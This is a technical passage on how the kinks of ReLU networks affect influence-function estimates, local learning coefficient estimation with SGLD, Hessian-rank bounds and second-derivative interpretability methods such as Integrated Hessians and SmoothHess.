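*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses metagradients to predict the effect of removing training data. It fixes the initial weights and batch order, so the data alone determines the trained model. This makes perfect prediction possible in principle by removing the random variation between runs that would limit any method's accuracy.

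They removed random subsets containing 1% of the training data and compared the predicted and actual losses on test examples.

| Model | Spearman correlation, MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B on instruction data | 0.97 | no better than random guessing |

The Gemma result is more informative about kinks because it shows that influence estimates can fail severely without them. Gemma-2B is a language model whose feed-forward layers use a gated form of GELU, which has no kinks, yet the earlier methods failed completely on it. MAGIC succeeded on the same kind of model by following training exactly instead of approximating its endpoint. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, which are designed to predict the average over many training runs, not the outcome of one particular run.

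MAGIC does not solve the theoretical problem with ReLU. It assumes that the trained model responds smoothly to the data weights, and Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures do not satisfy this assumption. As the previous section showed, differentiating through training on a ReLU network still leaves out the jumps that kinks cause.

MAGIC's predictions had roughly the right scale as well as the right order. If they were equally accurate on a network known to use ReLU, that would be strong evidence that the missing jumps matter little in practice. An error like the one in the threshold example, where the estimate is half the true response, would make the predictions consistently too small.

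### A better Hessian, or none

Large networks require approximations to the Hessian, which can cause errors unrelated to kinks. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) separates K-FAC's approximation into three steps and examines which one harms influence estimates most. It finds that more faithful Hessian approximations give better estimates.

Removing every approximation from K-FAC leads to the Gauss–Newton matrix, which contains no boundary curvature on a ReLU network. This matrix would give the best possible first-order estimate of the PBRF, but that estimate could still be wrong about the effect of retraining on the original targets.

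*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by using a covariance, as in the formula from the previous section. The method estimates this covariance by sampling many parameter vectors near the trained one with SGLD, a noisy version of gradient descent.

An extra term in the sampler pulls the parameters back towards their trained values w*. Suppose the sampling density is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where L is the average training loss, and β and γ set the strength of the two terms. If the loss were exactly quadratic, with Hessian H, the covariance matrix of the parameters would be

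(nβH + γI)⁻¹

To first order, this gives the damped influence formula with λ = γ/(nβ), up to a constant factor, so the pull towards w* acts as damping.

On a ReLU network, Bayesian influence functions can disagree with Hessian-based ones, because the covariance they use also reflects the curvature from kinks if the parameter samples spread across many of them, but not if the samples stay within one cell. This makes Bayesian influence functions a promising option for ReLU networks, but their estimates depend on how widely the samples spread. If the samples spread too widely, the estimates also reflect parts of the loss that have little to do with removing one example.

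### How much of the failure comes from kinks?

Kinks account for only a small part of the failure in the experiments on neural networks. Most of the measured gap comes from unfinished training, multiple minima and damping, which also affect smooth networks. However, the hinge-loss test shows that kinks can cause a large error when these other problems are absent. A better optimiser or a more accurate Hessian could therefore expose an error from kinks in ReLU networks that is now hard to see.

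None of these studies changes the treatment of kinks in a neural network while keeping everything else the same. Comparing a ReLU network with a tanh or GELU network is not enough, because the two would end training with different weights, residuals and sharpness. A better experiment would extend the hinge-loss test to hidden units:

1. Train a small ReLU network with weight decay until its loss stops falling, on a task that it cannot fit exactly. The errors need to be systematic, because random label noise cancels out of the boundary curvature.
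2. Compute two influence estimates at the same trained weights. One uses the regular Hessian. The other replaces ReLU's second derivative with a bump of area 1, wide enough to cover many examples, as Dauphin and colleagues did for the gradient penalty.
3. Remove groups of examples of different sizes and retrain from the trained weights with small steps on the full dataset. Groups are preferable to single examples because the number of kinks that a single removal crosses varies too much.
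4. Fit a line to the actual changes against the predicted ones, and report its slope as well as the correlation.

If kinks cause the error, the estimate with the bump should have a slope close to 1, and the estimate with the regular Hessian should not. A second check would be to reduce the weight on a group by half as much. The relative error from missing boundary curvature should then stay about the same, as long as the parameters still cross many kinks, while the relative error from ordinary smooth nonlinearity should roughly halve.

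Two control networks would make the result easier to interpret. The two estimates should agree on a ReLU network that fits its data almost exactly, because the boundary curvature is close to zero there. Setting the activation's second derivative to zero in a GELU network should produce the same kind of error as the regular Hessian does on a ReLU network with large residuals.

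## Do learning-coefficient estimates remain valid when the network is not analytic?

Learning-coefficient estimates usually remain meaningful on a ReLU network, because neither the coefficient's definition nor its standard estimator uses second derivatives. The theorems that connect the coefficient to prediction error are less certain to hold, because they assume an analytic loss and a ReLU network can have coefficients that no analytic loss allows. Calculations below are original to this report unless a source is named.

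### Measuring volume near a minimum

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient (LLC) through volume. Let w* be a minimum of the population loss, which is the loss averaged over the data distribution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

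The exponent λ is the LLC. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, and when it is 1 the logarithm disappears. In that case, halving ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying a parameter to half the tolerance takes λ more bits. The learning coefficient of a whole model is the smallest LLC among its global minima.

With one parameter, the coefficient follows directly from the width of the interval:

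| Loss | Values of w with loss below ε | Coefficient | Second derivative that software returns at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| absolute value of w | −ε to ε | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same computed second derivative, although one minimum is very flat and the other is a sharp corner. A loss with two continuous derivatives stays below some multiple of the squared distance from its minimum, so its coefficient is at most 1/2 per parameter. A coefficient above that limit therefore indicates a kink.

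The learning coefficient depends on the power of ε, not on the constant in front, so w² and 100w² both have a coefficient of 1/2. In the earlier threshold example with a constant target, the regular Hessian is 0.25 and the population Hessian is 0.125, but both imply a coefficient of 1/2. Boundary curvature affects the coefficient only in directions where it changes whether the loss has any curvature.

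Sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled, but the LLC does not. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves the LLC unchanged. The two rescaled copies of v · ReLU(wx) with sharpness 2 and 100.01 both have an LLC of 1/2.

### Where the theory needs an analytic loss

In Watanabe's theory, the learning coefficient determines how well a Bayesian model predicts. Such a model averages over all parameters, weighting each by a prior and by how well it fits the data. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, assigns to the training data. For n examples it equals

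n · (training loss at w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability

One more example increases the free energy, on average, by the model's expected loss on that example. The λ log n term therefore implies an excess loss of about λ/n on new data. If the loss has positive curvature in all d parameter directions, λ is d/2 and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion.

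The proof uses analyticity in two places. One is Heisuke Hironaka's theorem that a suitable change of coordinates turns any analytic loss, near a minimum where its value is zero, into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). The change of coordinates also multiplies volumes by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). The coefficient is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), which is always a positive rational number. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ already has this form, with no extra volume factor, so its coefficient is 1/4, the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4.

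The theory also assumes analyticity when it compares the training loss with the population loss. Each example's log-likelihood must be an analytic function of the parameters, in a mean-square sense over the data. The theory further requires "relatively finite variance", which means that all optimal parameters make the same predictions and that the mean squared log-likelihood ratio is at most a constant times its mean. This condition holds automatically if the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data, though they describe the theory's technical assumptions as sufficient rather than necessary.

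Averaging over the data can make the population loss analytic, but not the individual log-likelihoods. For f(x) = ReLU(x − θ), the derivative of the output with respect to θ is −1 where x is above θ and 0 elsewhere. Moving θ by a small amount h changes this derivative by 1 on a fraction of examples proportional to h. The root-mean-square change is therefore proportional to √h, which is much larger than h, so no second derivative exists in the mean-square sense. The theorem does not cover a ReLU network whose kinks can move through the data, even where the population loss is smooth.

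The lack of analyticity matters little at an isolated minimum if the model is correctly specified and its Fisher information matrix is invertible. Classical large-sample theory then gives a learning coefficient of d/2, where d is the number of parameters, and requires only one mean-square derivative. However, people use learning coefficients mainly for minima that are not isolated, where this result doesn't apply.

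### A dead unit has a coefficient of zero

A unit that is off for every input produces a coefficient that is impossible for an analytic loss. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − θ) with a target of zero, half the squared error as the loss, and x uniform between −1 and 1. For θ between −1 and 1, the population loss is

L(θ) = (1 − θ)³/12

For θ above 1, the unit is off for every input and the loss is exactly zero. All parameters near such a θ also have zero loss, so the volume doesn't shrink with ε and the coefficient is 0. At θ = 1 the coefficient is also 0, because half of the neighbourhood has zero loss.

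An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so an analytic loss has a coefficient of 0 only if it is constant. In the Bayesian free energy, the log n term vanishes when the coefficient is 0. This makes sense because the data don't constrain the threshold of a dead unit. A low LLC on a ReLU network can therefore simply reflect many dead units.

Whether a first-layer unit can be dead depends on the data. If x were normally distributed instead, this unit would be on for some share of inputs at every θ, and the loss would never reach zero. In later layers, a unit with negative weights and a negative bias is always off, whatever the data distribution, because its inputs are outputs of earlier ReLU units and so are never negative.

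### Known values and bounds for ReLU networks

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) derives exact learning coefficients for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Aoyagi divides the input space into regions according to which units are on, and removes units that are off everywhere. Within each region the network is linear in its input, so the problem reduces to two-layer linear networks, whose coefficients Aoyagi had already derived. The hidden units fall into groups, and the ReLU network's coefficient is the sum of the groups' linear coefficients. The result assumes normally distributed noise, a target that the network can represent, relatively finite variance, and a prior that is positive at the optimal parameters.

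A simple case of this reasoning has three units without biases, one input that takes both signs, and a target of zero. If all the incoming weights are positive, the output is (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃)x for positive x and zero for negative x. The output matches the target whenever the sum in brackets is zero, which is only one condition on six parameters. The learning coefficient is therefore 1/2, compared with 3 for a model with six well-determined parameters.

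*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound for analytic activations such as swish. With one input, one output and a target of zero, the bound depends on the powers in the activation's Taylor series. These are added from the lowest up, for as long as neither their sum nor the number of terms exceeds the number of hidden units. Twice the coefficient is at most the number of terms added. Swish has terms of order 1, 2, 4 and so on, so with three hidden units two terms count (1 + 2 = 3), and the coefficient is at most 1. Kurumadani reports that the bound agrees with previously known values when there is one input. The rule does not apply to ReLU, which has no Taylor series at zero.

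Aoyagi's derivation does not address how the boundaries between regions move with the parameters. Moving a boundary by a small distance δ affects a share of inputs of order δ and changes the output on those inputs by order δ, which adds a term of order δ³ to the loss. This term is negligible if the loss already grows like δ², but it can change the local learning coefficient in directions where the quadratic term vanishes.

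Two units that share a kink show the difference. The network v₁ReLU(x − θ₁) + v₂ReLU(x − θ₂), with target ReLU(x) and x uniform between −1 and 1, has a minimum at v₁ = v₂ = ½ and θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. If the regions stay fixed, the only conditions for a perfect fit are v₁ + v₂ = 1 and v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, which give a coefficient of 1. But moving the thresholds to −t and t creates a triangular error of height t/2 between them, and the loss rises to t³/24. This direction adds 1/3 to the coefficient, so the local coefficient is 4/3. The coefficient of the whole model is still 1, because equally good parameters exist at which one unit is dead. The fixed-region calculation therefore gives the right value for the model here, but not for this minimum.

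For deeper networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove an upper bound. They assume normally distributed noise and a true function that is itself a ReLU network, no deeper or wider than the one being trained. The proof constructs a set of good parameters and measures its volume:

1. The weights and biases that correspond to the true network stay within 1/√n of their true values.
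2. Surplus units receive negative incoming weights and biases, which keep them off. Their exact values are otherwise free.
3. Surplus layers receive positive weights and biases, so their ReLUs pass everything through. The final layer compensates for the resulting linear transformation.

ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the output of such a network is within order 1/√n of the truth and its excess loss is of order 1/n. The set's volume shrinks like n^(−λ), where 2λ is the number of parameters in step 1. The argument uses no derivatives, so kinks don't affect it.

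If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the bound on the learning coefficient is half the number of parameters in the true network. For a true network with one input, three hidden units and one output, the bound is 10/2 = 5, even if the trained network has 100 hidden units and 301 parameters. For other inputs, Nagayasu and Watanabe add half the number of connections from surplus first-layer units to true units in the next layer, because they cannot guarantee that the surplus units are off.

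The theorem does not give the coefficient's exact value. It bounds the free energy, which adds up the prediction errors at every sample size, so it does not bound the error at each n. But if the expected error behaves like a constant divided by n, that constant is at most 5 in the example.

Lau and colleagues also describe how Chen and colleagues followed theoretical and estimated LLCs during the training of a toy model of superposition, a small ReLU network that has to store more features than it has hidden dimensions. The loss and the LLC moved in steps, in opposite directions. This suggests that the LLC can track changes in a ReLU network, at least in one simple enough for exact calculation.

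### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For larger networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the same sampler that Bayesian influence functions use, including its pull of strength γ towards the trained parameters w*. They set the factor nβ in its density to t = n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. With L_n as the training loss, the procedure is as follows:

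1. Start at w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch, multiply it by t, and add γ(w − w*).
3. Move against this vector by η/2 times its length, where η is the step size, then add normal noise with variance η to each parameter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss levels off, and discard the samples up to that point.
5. Average the batch losses over the remaining samples, subtract L_n(w*), and multiply by t.

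The result is the estimated LLC. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ and we ignore the pull, the volume of parameters with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampling density multiplies this volume by e^(−tε). The average excess loss is then exactly λ/t, and multiplying it by t gives λ. This argument doesn't require an analytic loss, so it works for |w| as well as for w².

The choice t = n/log n comes from Watanabe's theory. At this value, the average of n · L_n over the samples matches the free energy to leading order. Lau and colleagues conjecture that using the pull instead of a strict boundary around w* gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

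In practice the pull biases the estimate downwards. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ · h / (h + γ/t)

instead of ½. Directions with curvature well below γ/t therefore hardly count.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks because Aoyagi's earlier work gives their exact learning coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. These networks have no activation function, so the test doesn't show whether the estimates remain accurate for networks with kinks.

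Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard ReLU network, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. No exact LLC values exist for this network, so they recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. Counting the dead units in each run would help interpret the pattern, because more dead units would also lower the LLC.

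In a separate experiment on a small ReLU network, SGLD was as accurate as a sampler that uses the gradient on the full dataset. This suggests that minibatch noise does not make SGLD less accurate, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of kinks.

### What kinks do to the sampler

Standard error bounds for Langevin samplers assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate, which is not true of a ReLU network. But the kinks from individual examples should have little effect on the estimate, because each is tiny on the scale the estimator measures.

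In the threshold example with target 2x − 1, the minimum of the training loss falls exactly on a kink in about a third of datasets. Strictly, the training loss has a learning coefficient of 1 at such a minimum and 1/2 at a minimum between kinks. But the slopes beside the kink are of order 1/n and the next kinks are about 1/n away, so the kink affects only loss differences of order 1/n². The estimator's samples have an average excess loss of λ log n/n. With 1,000 examples and λ = 1/2, that is about 0.0035, while the kink's effect is roughly 0.000001. The samples have a standard deviation of about 0.12 in θ, and an interval of that length contains nearly 60 kinks. The estimate should therefore be close to 1/2, the coefficient of the population loss, whether or not the minimum is on a kink.

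A single kink also has little effect on the sampler's path. Crossing it changes the gradient by order 1/n, or 1/log n after multiplication by t. This changes the step by order η/(2 log n), far less than the random noise of size √η. Like SGD from a random start, the sampler almost never lands exactly on a kink after its first step.

Kinks that all examples share are more troublesome. Suppose the loss is c times the absolute value of w, so its true coefficient is 1, and ignore the pull. Once the sampler has settled, the average of w² is the same before and after a step. Expanding the square gives the estimate exactly:

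estimated LLC = 1 + ηt²c²/4

For the smooth loss ½hw², the same calculation gives an estimate of ½/(1 − ηth/4). Lau and colleagues used n = 1,000,000 and η = 0.00000005 for linear networks with about a million parameters. At these settings, the estimate is 0.5005 for the smooth loss with h = 1 (an error of 0.1%) and 1.65 for the kinked loss with c = 0.1 (an error of 65%). Halving the step size halves the error, so repeating the estimate with a smaller step would reveal the problem.

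Dead units cause a milder error. In the earlier example, the true coefficient is 0 at θ = 1, the edge of the dead region. With γ = 1 and the population loss in place of the loss on a data sample, the estimator returns about 0.07 for n = 1,000 and 0.013 for n = 1,000,000. The estimate converges slowly because some sampled values of θ always fall on the side where the unit is on.

As with Bayesian influence functions, a very strong pull could keep the samples inside one cell, and the estimate would then describe only that cell.

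### Does the Hessian's rank stay below twice the coefficient?

Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that at any local minimum of an analytic population loss, the rank of the Hessian (its number of non-zero eigenvalues) is at most 2λ, where λ is the LLC.

The proof begins with a change of coordinates that splits the excess loss into ‖u‖² + R(v), where u has as many components as the Hessian's rank r, and R is a non-negative remainder without quadratic terms. Wherever the excess loss is below ε, u must be shorter than √ε, so the volume of that region is at most a constant times ε^(r/2). The learning coefficient λ is therefore at least r/2. It can be larger because R also limits the volume. In one of the paper's linear examples, the Hessian has rank 12, which gives a lower bound of 6, but λ is 7.

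The splitting step works for any loss with three continuous derivatives, and the volume argument requires no derivatives. The inequality should therefore also hold for the population Hessian of a ReLU network wherever averaging makes the loss that smooth. It may fail for the regular Hessian. If negative boundary curvature exactly cancels the regular curvature in one direction, the population loss can behave like w⁴ there. Twice the learning coefficient is then 1/2, which is less than the regular Hessian's rank of 1.

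Muta and Imaizumi also bound the gap between training and test error near a global minimum by a term proportional to √(λ/n), plus terms for the size of the neighbourhood and for chance. They first prove a bound that uses the Hessian's rank, then replace the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer the LLC to the rank.

Muta and Imaizumi tested the inequality on GELU and ReLU networks with three normally distributed inputs and a target of zero. The networks had either one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. For GELU, twice the estimated LLC was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. The ReLU results did not clearly support the inequality, a failure they attribute to ReLU not being analytic.

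The choice of test parameters is a more specific reason to distrust the ReLU comparison. Muta and Imaizumi evaluated each network at five parameter settings that make its output zero. In each, between zero and four units of the last hidden layer have incoming weights of zero, the other units in that layer have outgoing weights of zero, and the remaining weights are random.

A ReLU unit with zero incoming weights is at its kink for every input. Software normally sets ReLU's slope to 0 there, so it computes zero curvature in the incoming weights, even though the averaged loss is curved. If the unit has outgoing weight v and incoming weight vector w, half the squared error averages to ¼v²‖w‖², which has curvature v²/2 in every direction of w. GELU has a slope of ½ at zero, so software computes nonzero curvature in the corresponding case.

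Calculating the ranks for the network with five hidden units shows how much this matters:

| Units with zero incoming weights | Hessian rank, GELU | Computed Hessian rank, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

The two networks are comparable only in the first row. In the other rows, the sampler immediately moves off the kink and is affected by curvature that the computed ReLU Hessian omits. This omission makes the computed rank too low, which would make the bound look looser than it is, so it cannot by itself cause a violation of the inequality. The boundary curvature of the other units does not cause the violation either, because the network fits its target exactly and the residuals are zero.

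If the computed rank exceeds twice the estimated LLC in these tests, the estimate must be too low, and the sampler's settings make this likely. With 1,024 inputs and γ = 1, the ratio γ/t is about 0.007, so a direction with that curvature contributes only half of what it should to the estimate. The chains were also short, at 2,500 steps of size 0.0003, with the first 750 discarded. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the samples take about 1,350 steps to approach their full spread. Both problems also affect GELU networks, which may be why the inequality held only roughly for them.

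A fairer test would use only settings without zero incoming weights, where both networks have rank 5 and 2λ is exactly 5. It would also run longer chains and repeat the estimate with smaller values of γ. If the GELU and ReLU estimates then both approached 5, the sampler's settings would better explain the original results. If only the GELU estimate approached 5, kinks would be the more likely cause.

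## Can second derivatives with respect to the input explain a ReLU network's predictions?

Second derivatives with respect to the input cannot directly explain a ReLU network's predictions. Inside a cell, the network's logit (its score for a class before the softmax) is linear in the input, so the logit's input Hessian is zero and no two features appear to interact. Researchers can get a non-zero result by differentiating a different quantity or smoothing each kink over some distance, but the result then depends on the quantity or distance they choose.

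Second derivatives with respect to the input are the hardest case for curvature-based tools. A ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear in the input, so all their curvature is at the kinks and their input Hessian is zero everywhere else. The parameter Hessian also misses the curvature at kinks, but it still contains the Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual term.

### A product with no visible interaction

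Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For tiny changes, the mixed second derivative measures this. Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When each input is 0 or 1, the output is the product x₁x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if x₂ = 1 and nothing if x₂ = 0, so the features clearly interact. But f is constant near (0, 0) and equals x₁ + x₂ − 1 near (1, 1), so the mixed second derivative is zero at both points. The other two corners lie on the kink, where software normally returns zero as well. (The calculations for this network are original, not published results.)

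Four evaluations of the network are enough to find the interaction:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 1

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which studies interventions on a model's internal activations, proves that for a smooth function, such a difference equals the second derivative in the two directions of change, averaged over the region between the four points. In the product network, all of that average comes from the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

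### Differentiating the loss instead of the logit

The cross-entropy loss is curved even where the logits are linear. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive its exact input Hessian for a ReLU network:

Hessian = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

The columns of W are the gradients of the logits with respect to the input, and p contains the softmax probabilities. The matrix they form is the input-space counterpart of the Gauss–Newton matrix and has no negative eigenvalues. It is also convenient to compute. Finding its eigenvalues and eigenvectors for an ImageNet image took about 4.2 seconds with a ResNet-50.

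However, all of this curvature comes from the softmax. Suppose f is one of two logits and the other is fixed at 0. At (1, 1), the probability p of the first class is 0.73, and the mixed second derivative of its loss, −log p, is p(1 − p) = 0.20. A linear classifier with the logit x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives exactly the same value, although its logit has no interaction between the inputs. The mixed second derivative of p is −0.09, so even the sign depends on whether one differentiates the loss or the probability.

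The loss Hessian also adds little to the gradient when the classifier is confident. Suppose there are c classes, the predicted class has probability p₁, and each other class has probability ε. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has one eigenvalue of cεp₁ and c − 2 eigenvalues of ε. With 1,000 classes and 90% confidence, the largest eigenvalue is 900 times the next largest. Multiplying its eigenvector by W gives a vector parallel to the gradient of the loss for the predicted class. The Hessian therefore mostly repeats information in the gradient, unless W greatly magnifies the other directions.

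Singla and colleagues prove that explanations with and without the Hessian become nearly the same in the limit of many classes and high confidence. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they found that the two were similar for confident predictions and differed for uncertain ones. They conjecture that the Hessian makes explanations of uncertain predictions more faithful. That may be true of explanations of the loss, but the Hessian adds information about how the softmax weighs classes against each other, not about how the network combines features.

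### Replacing ReLU after training

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, swap every ReLU in a trained network for softplus, without retraining. They then apply a method called Integrated Hessians, which adds up second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the input x. For two different features i and j, the interaction is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

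with the derivative evaluated at x′ + αβ(x − x′). With a further term for each feature on its own, the values add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The path matters as much as the softplus. Janizek and colleagues describe a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network's output is flat around all four data points, so the Hessian at any of them would be zero even with a smooth activation. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the bends and reveals a negative interaction.

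In the product network, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input, Γ₁₂ approaches (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, as the softplus width τ shrinks to zero. The limit is non-zero because the path crosses the kink. With a baseline of (0.6, 0.6), the path crosses no kink and the limit is zero, so the choice of baseline determines which kinks contribute to Γ₁₂. A narrower softplus also requires more points along the path to avoid missing the kink, and the number of points in Janizek and colleagues' bound grows as 1/τ².

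Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, also temporarily replace ReLU with softplus, but they average the absolute second derivatives over a dataset instead of integrating along a path. In a synthetic credit dataset with one planted interaction, their method identified the correct pair of features. The size of the average depends partly on how the inputs are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the unit square, the average mixed derivative in the product network approaches 1 as τ shrinks, provided the dataset is large enough to keep many inputs near the kink. This average describes the network across the dataset rather than explaining a single prediction.

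It is debatable whether explaining the altered network also explains the original. Najafi and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may shift slightly during the analysis. Janizek and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that the swap barely changes a network's outputs and gradients. But two functions with almost the same values and gradients can have very different second derivatives.

The product network shows both problems. At (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the kink, the mixed derivative with softplus is 1/(4τ), or 2.5 for τ = 0.1 and 25 for τ = 0.01. A wide softplus avoids such large values but changes what the network computes. The four-point interaction is 1 in the original network but falls to 0.86 for τ = 0.1 and 0.24 for τ = 1. Comparing this interaction before and after replacing ReLU with softplus is a simple test of whether the smoothed network is a fair substitute.

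The choice of smooth function matters too. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) found that softplus produced noisy interaction patterns in image classifiers, so they replaced ReLU with a different function. If the formula they print is that function's slope, the slope rises to 1 just below zero, drops to 0 at zero, then rises to 1 again. Automatic differentiation would include both rises but not the drop, doubling the total curvature. A common factor of two would have little effect on their method, because it uses the Hessian only to find strongly interacting pixels and scores them with gradients.

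### Averaging over nearby inputs

In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) smooth the network's output without changing the network itself. They add normally distributed noise δ to the input, with standard deviation σ in each direction, and define h(x) as the average of f(x + δ). SmoothHess is the Hessian of h. Averaging the network's own Hessians at the noisy inputs would not work, because nearly all of them are zero.

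For a single input, the derivation takes three steps. Let q be the density of the noise.

1. The smoothed function is h(x) = ∫ f(z) q(z − x) dz.
2. Its slope is the average slope nearby, h′(x) = ∫ f′(z) q(z − x) dz.
3. In this integral, x appears only in q, so differentiating again requires only the derivative of q. For a normal density, q′(u) = −(u/σ²) q(u), which gives h″(x) = E[δ · f′(x + δ)]/σ².

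With several inputs, the formula becomes

Hessian of h = E[δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ]/σ²

This expression measures whether the gradient changes systematically with the displacement. Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal distributions, implies that the expression also equals the average Hessian of f when f is smooth enough. That equality fails for a ReLU network, but Torop and colleagues prove that the expression still gives the Hessian of h for any f with bounded slopes.

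For a single ReLU at its kink, the formula gives 1/(σ√(2π)), the density of the noise there. This density plays the same role as the density of pre-activations at zero in the formula for boundary curvature in parameter space.

Torop and colleagues estimate the Hessian by adding random noise to the input many times and computing the gradient at each noisy input. They multiply each noise vector by its gradient, average the products, and then average the result with its transpose to make it symmetric. The full matrix has one entry for each pair of input features, or about ten billion for an ImageNet image, so the method is impractical at that size without further approximation.

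The noise level σ determines which kinks affect the answer. SmoothHess gives the following mixed derivatives for the product network:

| σ | At (1, 1) | At (0.5, 0.5), on the kink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 2.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If the noise is small, the samples around (1, 1) never reach the kink, and if it is large, they spread so widely that the kink has little effect.

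Smoothing the output also treats all directions equally, unlike smoothing each unit. Torop and colleagues trained a ReLU network to memorise the function K · x₁x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, the formula for the memorised function gives E[Kδ₁²]/σ², which equals the average of the four values, 2.5, for any σ. The SmoothHess estimates stayed close to 2.5 for noise variances from about 0.003 to 1. The Hessian of the softplus version was close to 2.5 only for a narrow range of softplus widths.

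In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have a length close to σ√d, where d is the number of inputs. To describe changes of size r, Torop and colleagues therefore set σ to about r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs, this gives σ = 0.018 for changes of size 1.

They tested how well different gradients and Hessians predict a logit at random points within a given distance of an image. The table shows the mean squared error for points within a distance of 1.

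| Prediction based on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.067 | 0.060 | 5.0 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.000065 | 0.25 |
| Averaged gradient and SmoothHess | 0.000067 | 0.000043 | 0.12 |

SmoothHess with the averaged gradient had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and distance, even though only three values of σ were tried, compared with over 100 softplus widths.

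Most of the improvement comes from averaging the gradient, which suggests that the slope in a single cell does not represent the surrounding region well. Adding SmoothHess reduces the error by a further factor of four to six. It helps less in designing adversarial attacks, which are small changes meant to make a classifier fail. On CIFAR-10, attacks of size 0.4 reduced accuracy to 15% with SmoothHess and 17% with the averaged gradient alone. At size 1, the averaged gradient alone did better, reducing accuracy to 0%, compared with 4.5% with SmoothHess.

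### How far can an explanation change?

As σ shrinks, SmoothHess becomes concentrated on the kinks. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, define the Hessian of a ReLU network directly as this limit. They use Dirac deltas, idealised spikes with zero width and an area of 1. For a network ReLU(w₁ · x) + ReLU(w₂ · x), where w₁ and w₂ are now weight vectors, the Hessian is

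w₁w₁ᵀ δ(w₁ · x) + w₂w₂ᵀ δ(w₂ · x)

where δ now stands for a spike instead of noise. This object has no usable value at a single point, but integrating it along a path gives the correct change in the gradient.

Dombrowski and colleagues use it to study manipulated explanations. In their example, the two units have weights w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (0.71, −0.71). An input can move from a cell where only the second unit is on to one where only the first is on, without changing the output. The gradient changes from w₂ to w₁, so the apparent effect of the second input feature reverses sign.

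They bound the squared change in the gradient by the number of kinks on the path times the product of the layers' squared weight norms. Counting kinks adds little, because the gradient's norm inside any cell is at most the product of the weight norms, so two gradients can differ by at most twice that product. This simpler bound is at least as tight when a path crosses four or more kinks. Both bounds are reasons to keep the weights small.

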